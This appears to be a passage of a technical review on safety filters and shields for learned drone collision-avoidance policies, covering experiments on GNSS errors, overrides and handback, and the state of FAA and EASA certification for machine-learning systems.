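| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
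| Following an aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers at once | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned switch did much better in three tasks and worse in two, where Miller and colleagues conclude that training had found a safe rule but not the best one. Neither rule allowed an accident in these runs, but with 100 runs per task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The safety proof covers the best possible policy, which a trained network only approximates. Miller and colleagues therefore kept only networks that had been safe in simulation, so the evidence that any one network is safe comes from testing.

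Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, keep a calculated safety check and use learning to make it less cautious. They flew a palm-sized quadrotor through a narrowing model canyon, where air bouncing off the walls pushed the drone around. Before each of the learned controller's actions, a computer calculated every position the drone could reach, given possible disturbances. If the drone might hit a wall or be unable to return to its current state, a conventional controller replaced the action.

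The baseline assumed the worst disturbance throughout the flight. The new version predicted the disturbance from recent measurements and allowed for three standard deviations on either side of the average. Over five flights with each version, the share of actions judged safe inside the canyon was 25% with the baseline and 63% with the new version.

This large gain on real hardware depends on a weaker assumption. A normally distributed disturbance falls outside three standard deviations about once in 370 steps. At the drone's 50 steps per second, that would be about every seven seconds if the steps were independent. One such step may not cause a crash, but the check no longer covers every case, and Hadjiloizou and colleagues note that it can't handle a sudden shove. The drone also got its position from a laboratory motion-capture system. For collision avoidance, the equivalent would be to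 infer the intruder's behaviour from its recent path, as *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* proposes.

### Restricting the policy in training or only in flight

Designers can apply any of these restrictions while the policy learns, or add them to a finished policy. A policy can learn without protection in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but it may learn habits that the restriction later blocks. If a policy has learned to pass oncoming traffic on the left, in the example it would propose a left turn, and a filter would turn the ownship slightly right instead. A second later, the policy would propose a left turn again. The ownship would fly along the edge of the safe set, in states the policy never encountered in training. Miller and colleagues point out that adding a shield after training does not guarantee that the combination performs as well as it could.

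A policy trained under a restriction learns to perform well within it, but still needs it in flight because the training never included unrestricted actions. Rastgoftar therefore applies the same mask in training and in flight. The mask must also apply when the learner estimates future reward. Suppose the best permitted action in some state is worth −150 points and a forbidden one appears to be worth −20. If the learner valued the state at −20, it would steer towards that state because of an action it could never take.

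Training a policy on a real aircraft without protection could destroy the aircraft, but filtering the policy's actions can make learning harder. In the example, projection replaces every proposed turn between 19 degrees left and 5 degrees right with the same gentle right turn. These proposals all earn the same reward, so the reward provides no information about which was better. Raguse and colleagues list this loss of information as a known weakness of projection.

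Hadjiloizou and colleagues' drone skips its learning step whenever the conventional controller overrides the learned one. The learned controller is therefore never updated based on actions it didn't choose, but it also learns nothing from those moments. Under the worst-case assumption, it would have missed about three-quarters of its practice in the canyon, so a less cautious check speeds up learning. However, it was trained to copy the conventional controller, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra practice leads to better flying.

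Raguse and colleagues prevent the learned component from correcting for the filter's interventions. A conventional controller flies their aircraft, and the learned component corrects for errors in the aircraft model by comparing the aircraft's response with that of an ideal reference. If guidance commanded a bank of 40 degrees and the filter stopped the aircraft at 30, the learned component would correct for the missing 10 degrees as if they came from a modelling error, and so oppose the filter more strongly. To prevent this, Raguse and colleagues feed the filter's correction into the reference as well, so the reference also falls short and no false error appears. When they left this step out of the simulation, the learned corrections grew until they reached their preset bounds.

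Changing the restriction during training can make the policy worse. Brorholt and colleagues update their shield every 1,000 episodes, and in three of their five tasks the policy's reward dropped after an update because the shield suddenly permitted different actions. In the aircraft task, more frequent updates made the finished policy less safe. It was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, and in 7.0% when it was updated every 2,000. Brorholt and colleagues also let the learner ignore the shield on 5% of steps. Otherwise, a robust shield could block an action because the learner hadn't tried it enough, and the learner would never collect the data to show that it was safe.

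Sunberg and colleagues trained their policy with the trusted law in place, and nothing overrides the policy's choice of D. Different choices of D can still produce the same turn, as all five do in the example. This does less harm than it would under projection because their method learns the values of states rather than of actions.

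## When does overriding a learned policy fail to make flight safer?

An override makes a flight safer only if the new action is better than the policy's own and the policy can continue safely afterwards. In one 2026 simulation study, a filter corrected the speed commands of drones in dense traffic, but the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) hardly changed. In another, a policy with memory collided more often after it regained control.

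### Two uses for one worst-case estimate

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulates delivery drones on fixed routes that cross and merge, with about 65 aircraft per episode. The drones can avoid each other only by changing speed. Once a second, a learned policy on each drone chooses to slow down by 2.57 metres per second, hold its speed, or speed up by the same amount. Speeds range from 7.5 to 36 metres per second. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

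Drones locate each other from broadcast positions, which come from satellite navigation. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that signals bouncing off buildings can shift a position by 10 to 60 m. That earlier study also supplied the airspace and the training method. The policy learned only from accurate data.

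Zongo and Wei then altered the position and speed data in the most misleading direction, so that drones appeared further apart than they were and seemed to be separating when they were approaching each other. A number R sets the size of the error. At R = 1, each position coordinate can be wrong by 60 m and each speed by 2 m/s, and at R = 0.5 by half as much. Headings stay correct. Zongo and Wei ran each setting for 100 episodes.

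Both of their remedies assume a maximum error, R_max, and calculate the most dangerous traffic picture that fits the received data. With R_max at 0.7, this moves each drone 42 m towards the other along both map axes, so the gap along each axis shrinks by 84 m. The remedies use this picture differently:

- The action filter tests the policy's command against a safety condition in the worst-case picture. If the command fails, the filter substitutes the nearest one that passes.
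- The observation filter shows the policy the worst-case picture instead of the received data and leaves its command alone.

### The results

With the action filter, the NMAC rate was statistically indistinguishable from the unfiltered policy's at every R_max. The observation filter, with R_max at 0.7, gave these rates:

| Error level R | NMACs per episode, no filter | NMACs per episode, observation filter |
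|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate data) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Across all the error levels Zongo and Wei tested, the mean fell from 0.24 to 0.02, which they report as a 90% reduction. How well the filter worked depended on R_max, and with R_max set to 0.1, it gave little protection once R reached 0.25.

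With accurate data, adding the filter raised NMACs from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, but the rate also rose with R_max at 1, so the effect is probably real. If so, the filter's value depends on how often the data are bad. It prevents 0.17 NMACs per episode at R = 0.25 and adds 0.06 with accurate data, so it lowers the total only if more than about a quarter of episodes have errors of that size. For errors at R = 1, the break-even share is about 9%.

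The filter also makes drones slow down earlier and more often. Zongo and Wei did not measure the delay.

Other kinds of false data can evidently do much more damage than errors that hide danger on a map. In the earlier study, a policy trained on accurate data had about 18 NMACs per episode at R = 0.95. In that study, R was the probability of a full-sized error each second, and the errors targeted weaknesses in the policy's value function.

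Zongo and colleagues responded by training a second policy on falsified data. This policy kept NMACs near zero up to an R of about 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary policy. At an R of 0.95, the second policy had about 5 NMACs per episode. They expect its advantage to shrink against an attacker who slowly shifts the reported position in one direction, but they did not test this. Zongo and Wei suspect this training and the observation filter would work well together, but they have not tried the combination.

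### How an action can pass the check and still lead to an NMAC

The action filter scores each pair of drones with a barrier function,

h = d² − 100² + α × d × s,

where d is the distance between them in metres and s is the speed at which they are separating, which is negative when they are closing. The weight α was normally 5 seconds. An action passes if

h one second later ≥ 0.8 × h now.

In almost every decision, at least one of the three actions passed. Zongo and Wei conclude from this that a lack of safe actions was not the problem, but an action that passes isn't necessarily safe.

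Two drones 80 m apart and separating at 20 m/s have an h of 6,400 − 10,000 + 8,000 = 4,400. A positive h is supposed to mean the drones are safe, but these are closer than the 100 m minimum. This does little harm by itself, because they are already moving apart.

Negative values of h cause more trouble, because the condition then requires only that h recover by a fifth each second. Suppose two drones cross at right angles, both at 20 metres per second, and are due to pass 90 m apart. Two seconds before the closest point, they are 106 m apart and h is −6,700. If they hold their speed, a second later they are 94 m apart and h is −5,100. The condition required −5,360 or better, so holding speed passes the check during the second in which the NMAC begins. h improves because the closing speed falls as the drones draw level, even though neither drone has done anything.

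The worst-case picture can also reverse the aircraft's relative positions. The published formulas subtract 84 m from the gap along each axis, even when the gap is smaller than that. Suppose the data are accurate and the ownship is 70 m east and 80 m north of an intruder, with the ownship flying west and the intruder north, both at 20 metres per second. They are 106 m apart and will be 78 m apart in a second. The shifted picture puts the ownship 14 m west and 4 m south of the intruder, as if the two had already passed each other, so holding speed again passes the safety check. The code may stop the shift at zero, though the formulas don't. If the code doesn't either, the observation filter gives the policy the same reversed picture, which might account for some of the extra NMACs with accurate data.

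Another weakness is that the one-second prediction keeps the other drone's speed fixed, even though that drone runs the same policy and the same filter. Suppose two drones are each 260 m from a crossing, again at right angles and at 20 metres per second. Leaving out the worst-case shift, h is 73,200, so the next value must be at least 58,560:

| Ownship's action | Predicted h | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
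| Slow down | 61,300 | yes |
| Hold speed | 57,200 | no |
| Speed up | 53,200 | no |

Both filters make the same calculation, so both drones slow down and still reach the crossing together. If one slowed to its minimum speed while the other flew on, they would pass 129 m apart. The two policies might have solved this by having one drone speed up and the other slow down, but the filter forbids speeding up. The published prediction also ignores the minimum speed, so the filter can approve further braking for a drone already flying at 7.5 metres per second, even though it can't fly any slower.

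Finally, the share of decisions with no passing action can't show whether safe actions ran out when they were needed, because it is an average over whole flights. A 10 km route takes about 500 seconds at cruising speed, so 65 drones make more than 30,000 decisions per episode. Suppose both drones had no passing action for the ten seconds before every NMAC. At 0.24 NMACs per episode, that would be about five decisions in 30,000, too few to see on a graph.

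This analysis follows from the published formulas, but it doesn't show which fault caused the simulated near mid-air collisions. Identifying the fault would require examining the last seconds before each one.

### Did the filter disrupt what the policy had learned?

Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, while the filter that overrides its commands looks only one second ahead. Replacing one command disrupts the sequence. The observation filter leaves the sequence intact but starts it earlier.

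Their main evidence comes from varying α. A larger α gives more weight to closing speed, so the filter flags as unsafe some encounters that the policy would have resolved. Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) under the action filter rose with α, and at 20 seconds there were more of them than under the unfiltered policy. The observation filter performed about equally well at every α.

The override rates fit this explanation less well. With R_max at 0.7 or below, the filter changed relatively few commands, so it could disrupt little. With R_max at 1 and small errors in the data, it changed nearly all of them, yet NMACs did not rise measurably, as they should have if disruption were the main problem. A filter that often accepts the wrong action would explain both results at least as well.

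In other settings, a filter that looks only one step ahead can act too late. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a robot running along a corridor, which has to turn before it can push itself away from a wall. The robot was unsafe in 26% of episodes with a one-step filter, compared with 16% under an unfiltered policy trained with an adjustable penalty for violations. A larger safety margin did not help, because by the time the filter reacted, no single action was strong enough.

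*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) compared two filters on a simulated quadrotor flying past two obstacles. One made the smallest correction at each moment. The other also used a learned estimate of later corrections, so it sometimes adjusted a command that was still acceptable. Both kept every flight safe, but the second needed half as much correction in total. In one flight, it also increased the minimum clearance from 6 cm to 22 cm.

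On a real drone, a one-step filter and the controller can work against each other at the edge of the safe area, causing oscillation. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), looking several steps ahead cut this oscillation from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. A filter can also trap an aircraft in an endless cycle or at an unwanted resting point, even if the aircraft never breaks a limit. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the possible side effects.

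Still, filters added after training often work. Of 120 finished policies that Kushwaha and Biron tested for safety, 78 passed without a filter and 114 passed with one. The filter reduced reward only slightly for the simulated quadrotors, but the average reward of ordinary policies on two running robots with a speed limit fell from 7,267 to 543 because the filter had to slow the robots down. Zongo and Wei's result is therefore evidence against one hand-designed filter with three coarse actions, not against correcting actions in general.

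### What a certificate would require

Zongo and Wei concede that action filtering can offer a guarantee that holds whatever the policy does, which a regulator may value more than a low NMAC count in simulation. Observation filtering can't offer this guarantee. Its safety depends on how the policy responds to the altered observations, so someone would still have to verify the policy itself.

The filter they tested doesn't yet come with such a guarantee. A proof would have to establish that:

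- every pair of drones starts more than 100 m apart with h at zero or above
- from every state the drones can then reach, some action passes that the drone can actually fly, with all nearby intruders counted at once
- the prediction allows for any speed change the other drones may make
- the action is safe for every true position that fits the data, and the real errors never exceed R_max.

Autenrieb and colleagues assume the second condition in their safety theorem rather than prove it. For a filter with only three speed changes, that condition would probably be the hardest to prove.

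The safety argument also depends on α. With α at 5 seconds, two drones 120 m apart can have a non-negative h only if they are closing at 7.3 metres per second or less, so they can't come within 100 m in the next second. With α at 1 second, h can be non-negative even if they are closing at 36 metres per second, which would put them 84 m apart a second later. For a one-second step, this part of the argument requires α to be at least 2 seconds. Yet in simulation, the action filter had fewer NMACs with α at 1 second, which fails this requirement, than at the larger values.

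Bad position data would also weaken the Sunberg law's guarantee. With errors at R = 0.7, the relative position of two aircraft can be wrong by 84 m along each axis, or 119 m diagonally. A D of 152 m would then ensure a miss distance of only 33 m, even if speeds and headings were known perfectly and the intruder flew straight. Of the five values of D, 305 m is the smallest that covers the error. A designer could raise the minimum D when the navigation data are poor, but the aircraft would then deviate more often.

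Developers of rule-based systems have also had to choose between fixed and variable margins. In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle describe adding a method for handling sensor errors to DAIDALUS. *Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems* compares this method with fixed safety buffers.

### When the policy gets control back

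*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after an override ends when the policy has a memory. In its simulations, a drone crosses a 20 m square among ten moving intruders. The policy receives tracks of only the three nearest intruders, which update irregularly and sometimes vanish, and the destination is hidden most of the time, so the policy needs memory. Even with only three intruders, a policy without memory reached the destination about 10% of the time.

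During an override, a supervisor steers while the policy keeps receiving observations and outputting turns that the drone doesn't fly, so the policy's memory fills with the results of the supervisor's decisions. To measure the effect, Conrad and colleagues flew each encounter twice with the same random numbers, once without interruption and once with an override of one or two seconds. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or in the 1.5 seconds after it, so that the supervisor's mistakes would not count against the policy.

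In 15% of pairs, the drone collided after the override but not in the uninterrupted flight. In 23%, it failed to complete a mission that it would otherwise have completed. These figures include only the cases where the override made the outcome worse, so the net effect could be much smaller. For example, if overrides changed outcomes at random, causing collisions in 15% of pairs and preventing them in another 15%, the first figure would still be 15% but the net effect on collisions would be zero.

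A second experiment gives better evidence that memory is part of the problem. Conrad and colleagues replayed the uninterrupted flight up to the moment of handback, then replaced the policy's memory with the one from the interrupted flight. The collision rate rose by 4.6%, even though the drone's position, heading and view of the traffic were unchanged. The rest of the harm presumably comes from the override moving the drone to a different position. The two effects also reinforce each other, because a wrong turn changes what the drone sees next, which alters its memory.

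Long overrides did more harm than several short ones:

| Overrides in one flight | Missions lost |
|---|---|
| Four of 0.5 seconds | about 30% |
| Two of 1 second | 37% |
| Three of 1 second | about 35% |
| One of 2 seconds | 48% |

Three one-second overrides lead to fewer lost missions than a single two-second override, even though they last longer in total. The policy may be able to update its memory when it briefly regains control between overrides. Resetting the memory each time the policy regained control made collisions more frequent because it also erased the policy's information about the traffic.

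Conrad and colleagues' successful remedy was to give the policy two more inputs, its own last proposed action and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. They tried three ways of connecting these inputs to the policy's memory. Collisions after handback fell from 15% of pairs to between 4% and 6%, and lost missions fell from 23% to between 7% and 14%, with best reductions of 74% and 69% respectively. Uninterrupted flights went as well as before. The original policy was trained with just as many overrides, so exposure to overrides alone doesn't explain the gain.

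The improvement varied more between designs when overrides responded to danger, as they would in service. In one test, the supervisor always took over when an intruder came within 2 m and handed back control once all intruders were more than 3 m away. The best design lost about 24% of missions, but another lost 47%, about the same as the original policy had lost in a similar test. When a human operator took over, losses fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%, but that test had one operator and 40 flights per design.

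Sunberg and colleagues' policy should be largely unaffected by this problem. It chooses D from the current positions and headings, so the only input an override could make out of date is the flag that records an earlier deviation. That flag would have to include deviations that the override caused. A policy that tracked an intruder's behaviour over time to judge whether it was likely to turn would be vulnerable.

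### Designing and testing the combination

Training a policy with its filter in place can also help outside simulation. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a small real drone trained this way followed a figure-eight path better, and with less abrupt commands, than one trained without the filter. But the filter can also prevent learning. In Kushwaha and Biron's simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, 4 of 10 training runs never started learning because the filter turned a wide range of commands into the same action. Adding a small penalty for each correction fixed all four.

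The rule for returning control to the learned policy needs as much care as the rule for overriding it. If both use the same threshold, small changes in the danger estimate can switch control back and forth. Conrad and colleagues avoid this by using separate limits of 2 m and 3 m. *AutoIntervene* (2026), which concerns robot arms, also sets separate criteria for the two switches.

Tests should continue well after control returns to the learned policy, and should count both the accidents that overrides prevent and those they cause. They should also include many flights with accurate data, because a filter designed for bad data can make those flights less safe. The override rate alone is weak evidence of safety, since the action filter in Zongo and Wei's study failed both when it rarely intervened and when it intervened almost constantly.

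The policy and the filter also have to be tested together, since each changes the situations in which the other operates. Kushwaha and Biron fix a list of filter settings in advance, test each with the policy on new episodes, and stop at the first setting that fails. If no more than 8 of 300 episodes are unsafe, they can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 5% per episode. Aviation would need far more episodes, and showing a risk below one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 with no failures.

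A test without violations shows that a filtered policy is safe only under the conditions tested. Kushwaha and Biron tried two learning methods. With one of them, the filtered policies never broke a protected limit in ordinary simulations of a quadrotor flying in three dimensions. When the researchers made the quadrotor 5% heavier, it dropped below its minimum altitude in every episode under the same policies.

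## What evidence do aviation authorities require?

Aviation authorities have accepted one optimised collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, after years of simulation, flight trials and committee review. They have no settled way to approve machine-learned systems, and most of the documents that would provide one are still drafts. A learned policy restricted by a trusted law could follow much of the same approval route as ACAS X, but the drafts have gaps that would affect approval of its learned part.

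### How ACAS X won acceptance

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting work on ACAS X in the early 2010s because TCAS gave too many alerts in busy airspace and its rules were hard to adapt. Katz and colleagues describe the evidence that followed, most of which came from simulated encounters. Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are so rare that almost no runs of an ordinary random simulation produce one. If one encounter in a billion ends in an NMAC, a reliable estimate of the NMAC rate takes billions of runs.

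Importance sampling gets around this by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and giving each one less weight. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an intruder turns sharply at the last moment in one encounter in 10,000. About ten of 100,000 ordinary runs would include such a turn. If the engineers make it happen in one run in ten, they get 10,000 examples, and each NMAC in those runs counts as a thousandth of an NMAC.

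Engineers can also search for failures directly with adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning program learns which events, such as intruder movements, are most likely to make the avoidance system fail. Collision avoidance was one of the method's first uses. It could search for plausible intruder turns that make the 2016 system's policy change D at a bad moment.

The developers flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in two major tests, far too few to measure a risk ratio. Even 279 random encounters without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 1%, and these were not random, since the scripts kept the aircraft safely apart. The team used the flights mainly to check and correct the simulator that the safety figures depended on. They also found several performance problems and learned what pilots thought of the alerts.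 A later nine-month evaluation in normal airspace across the United States led to changes in the traffic warnings and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

During the design work, the team reported regularly to committees of RTCA and EUROCAE, the US and European bodies that write avionics standards. Regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and controllers take part in these committees. Once the committees agreed, RTCA published the standard for ACAS Xa as DO-385A, which includes the logic as computer code. Manufacturers follow the FAA's technical standard order C-219 to build units that comply, and each type of aircraft needs a further approval for the installation.

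The authorities also set procedures for pilots and controllers. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with an order from TCAS. The avoidance system's orders now take priority over the controller's, and controllers stop giving separation instructions once they know that a crew is following such an order. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they order a manoeuvre, and researchers, operators and regulators collect these reports to look for faults in systems already in service.

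### Can regulators trust only simple rules?

Regulators have accepted ACAS X even though its logic is not a set of rules that people can read. No engineer wrote the entries in its table, and nobody could justify billions of them one by one. But a pilot carries out the airliner version's advice, and the committees could compare it with TCAS, which was already accepted. ACAS X is a more limited precedent for a small drone that steers itself, because the drone has no pilot on board and there is no long-established system to compare it with.

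One advantage of the 2016 policy over a neural network is that engineers could more easily find what their tests had missed. Software engineers normally measure how much of a program their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is of little use for a neural network, because every input exercises all the network's units to some degree and a single test can score 100%. In the 2016 policy, if the grids interpolate between neighbouring points, the value of any state depends on at most 16 of the 1,813 weights: eight from the three-coordinate grid, four from the two-coordinate grid and the four for the other features. Engineers could list the weights that no test encounter had used, then add encounters that use them.

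The ACAS X route is also expensive. The FAA paid to develop all four versions, and tuning alone took fifteen months. Manufacturers shared the result because they all use the published logic, but a drone company that trained its own policy for its own aircraft would bear the whole cost. An optimised system can be approved without a trusted law, as ACAS X was, so the best argument for a trusted law is that it might shorten this work.

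### Which parts need full assurance?

Industry standards for detect and avoid on unmanned aircraft include RTCA's DO-365 for larger aircraft, DO-386 for ACAS Xu and DO-396 for ACAS sXu, and ASTM International's F3442 for smaller aircraft. Some requirements in this field are limits on ratios measured over simulated encounters. ACAS sXu met one of these, a 40% limit on losses of well-clear separation, in simulations by Romani de Oliveira and colleagues.

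Another ASTM standard, F3269, covers runtime assurance, which military jets already use to avoid hitting the ground. As Singletary and colleagues describe, an automatic system monitors the terrain and the jet's path, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It can do this even when the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. Safety depends on the terrain data, the prediction, the decision to intervene and the recovery manoeuvre, so engineers have to verify those parts, but they don't have to prove that the pilot will fly sensibly.

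The same reasoning applies to a learned policy inside a trusted law. In the 2016 design, the law calculates every heading, so there is no switch between controllers to verify. Full assurance would still have to cover:

- the sensors and tracking software, because the law can't correct for an intruder in the wrong place
- the trusted law, including its fallback when no heading achieves D
- a check that substitutes a fixed D if the policy's answer is late, missing or out of range
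- the autopilot that flies the heading.

The policy could remain unverified only with a proof that covers changing values of D, not just each fixed one.

Even with that proof, the policy would have to meet a limit on the risk ratio. A policy that always chose 152 m would respect the restriction but might not meet the limit. So although the restriction can remove the need to prove things about the policy, engineers would still have to simulate the complete system with the policy they intend to fly, and repeat the simulations whenever they retrain it.

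### The FAA and EASA on machine learning

Aviation engineers grade each part of a system by the harm its failure could do. Failure of a level A part could be catastrophic, while failure of a level D part would have only minor effects. Parts whose failure could do more harm require more evidence. For conventional software, much of that evidence consists of tracing each line of code to a written requirement, which is impossible for the weights of a neural network. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page, assuring machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

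The FAA is developing the alternative one application at a time. Its 2024 roadmap, summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues, is a strategy and not a rule. The FAA plans to start with minor functions and with models that, like the 2016 policy, stop learning before they enter service. It also regards unmanned aircraft as a good place to gain experience.

In the main example so far, Collins Aerospace (where Cofer works) used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore the suggestion. It gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. The company and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could show compliance and recorded this in an approved issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle new certification questions.

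The FAA has also listed properties that applicants should measure in a trained model, but some of them are poorly suited to a policy that sets D. One is precision, which is how closely the output matches the expected output in the data. Nobody has a list of correct values of D, but engineers could calculate good values for a sample of states with a slower, more thorough search and compare the policy's output with those. Another property is sensitivity, which is how much the output changes after a small change in the input. D changes only in jumps, but different values often lead to the same turn, so measuring the change in heading would be more useful.

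The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance first. Initially, it will accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, meaning from examples with correct answers, and none at level A or B. The 2016 policy learned from rewards, so it falls outside these limits. A developer might meet the training requirement by teaching a network to imitate a finished policy, much as the ACAS Xu networks imitate a table, because imitation is supervised learning. The developer would still have to justify the original policy.

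EASA also classifies systems by how much they leave to people. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) places systems that act automatically under human oversight at Level 2 and those that operate with little or no human intervention at Level 3. A drone that must turn within seconds would probably be Level 3. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, and took comments until August 12.

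Both authorities have also taken a position that weakens Sunberg and colleagues' argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA doesn't lower a learned component's assurance level merely because it is a small part of a larger system, and that the FAA didn't do so for the Collins network. An applicant therefore can't justify assigning the policy to level D by citing the trusted law. A safety assessment would have to show that a bad choice for the value of D has only minor effects, which would be difficult because too small a value can lead to an NMAC with a crewed aircraft.

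The level matters because a planned joint standard for machine learning, EUROCAE's ED-324 and SAE International's ARP6983, will at first cover only levels C and D. Its committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. A separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

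The FAA also objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little on evaluating the finished one. That criticism favors a restricted policy, because the best evidence for such a policy concerns the finished system.

### Flying beyond the operator's sight

A collision-avoidance system is most useful when nobody on the ground can see the drone. In the United States, such flights generally need case-by-case permission. Part 107, the existing rule for small drones, requires a waiver for them, and the FAA grants exemptions and air-carrier certificates for some larger operations. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) reports seven certificated drone carriers.

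The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, published in August 2025, would make these flights routine. The legal deadline for the final version is December 7, 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under White House review on December 3.

The proposal would change right-of-way rules so that, in some circumstances, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. This would not apply to aircraft that are using airports or heliports, flying in the busier classes of controlled airspace, or flying over the most densely populated areas. But pilots can yield to a small drone only if they notice it in time, so a safety case shouldn't assume that the crewed aircraft will move. The US Government Accountability Office has found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft.

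Europe's main proposal on machine learning in aviation is unfinished too. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. The documents stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| FAA order C-219 | In force | ACAS Xa equipment |
| FAA Part 107 | In force | Small drones, with waivers for flight beyond sight |
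| FAA Part 108 | Proposed, final rule under review | Routine flight beyond sight |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | AI in general, applied to aviation through aviation rules |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published guidance | Level 1 and 2 systems |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning |
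| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Machine learning at levels C and D |

### A safety case for a restricted policy

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a policy that sets D inside a trusted law, it would have to establish at least the following:

| Claim | Evidence | Do authorities already recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
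| The tracks of other aircraft are accurate enough | Sensor and flight tests | Yes, for TCAS and ACAS X |
| No permitted sequence of D removes the last escape | A proof, plus checks that the software matches it | Partly: software checks are routine, but using the proof to exempt the policy is not |
| The system handles late, missing or invalid values of D | Conventional software tests | Yes |
| The complete system keeps the risk ratio low enough | Simulations, searches for failures and flight tests | Yes, for ACAS X |
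| The training was sound | Records of the simulator, sampled states, rewards and software versions | Mostly in drafts, with reinforcement learning the least developed |
| Faults in service will come to light | Flight records and incident reports | Yes, for TCAS and ACAS X |

All these claims would apply only within stated limits, such as the types of traffic and the fastest turn an intruder may make. EASA asks applicants to define these limits and to show that the training data represent real operations. The developers of the 2016 policy would struggle to justify training it against an intruder that swerves at random, and would probably have to retrain it on traffic drawn from radar recordings.

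The operator can also monitor whether real traffic stays within the proof's limits. If the proof covers intruder turns of up to 3 degrees per second, each drone can record how fast the aircraft it meets turn. Frequent faster turns would show that the proof didn't cover real traffic, perhaps before any NMAC occurred.

Katz and colleagues, Bezzecchi and colleagues, and EASA describe no approval of a learned collision-avoidance policy, with or without a trusted control law around it. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve its first machine-learning systems by the end of the year, but they name none for collision avoidance. Collins's agreement with the FAA covers a neural network that only advises on altitude, and the F-16 flights were an experiment with a human pilot.
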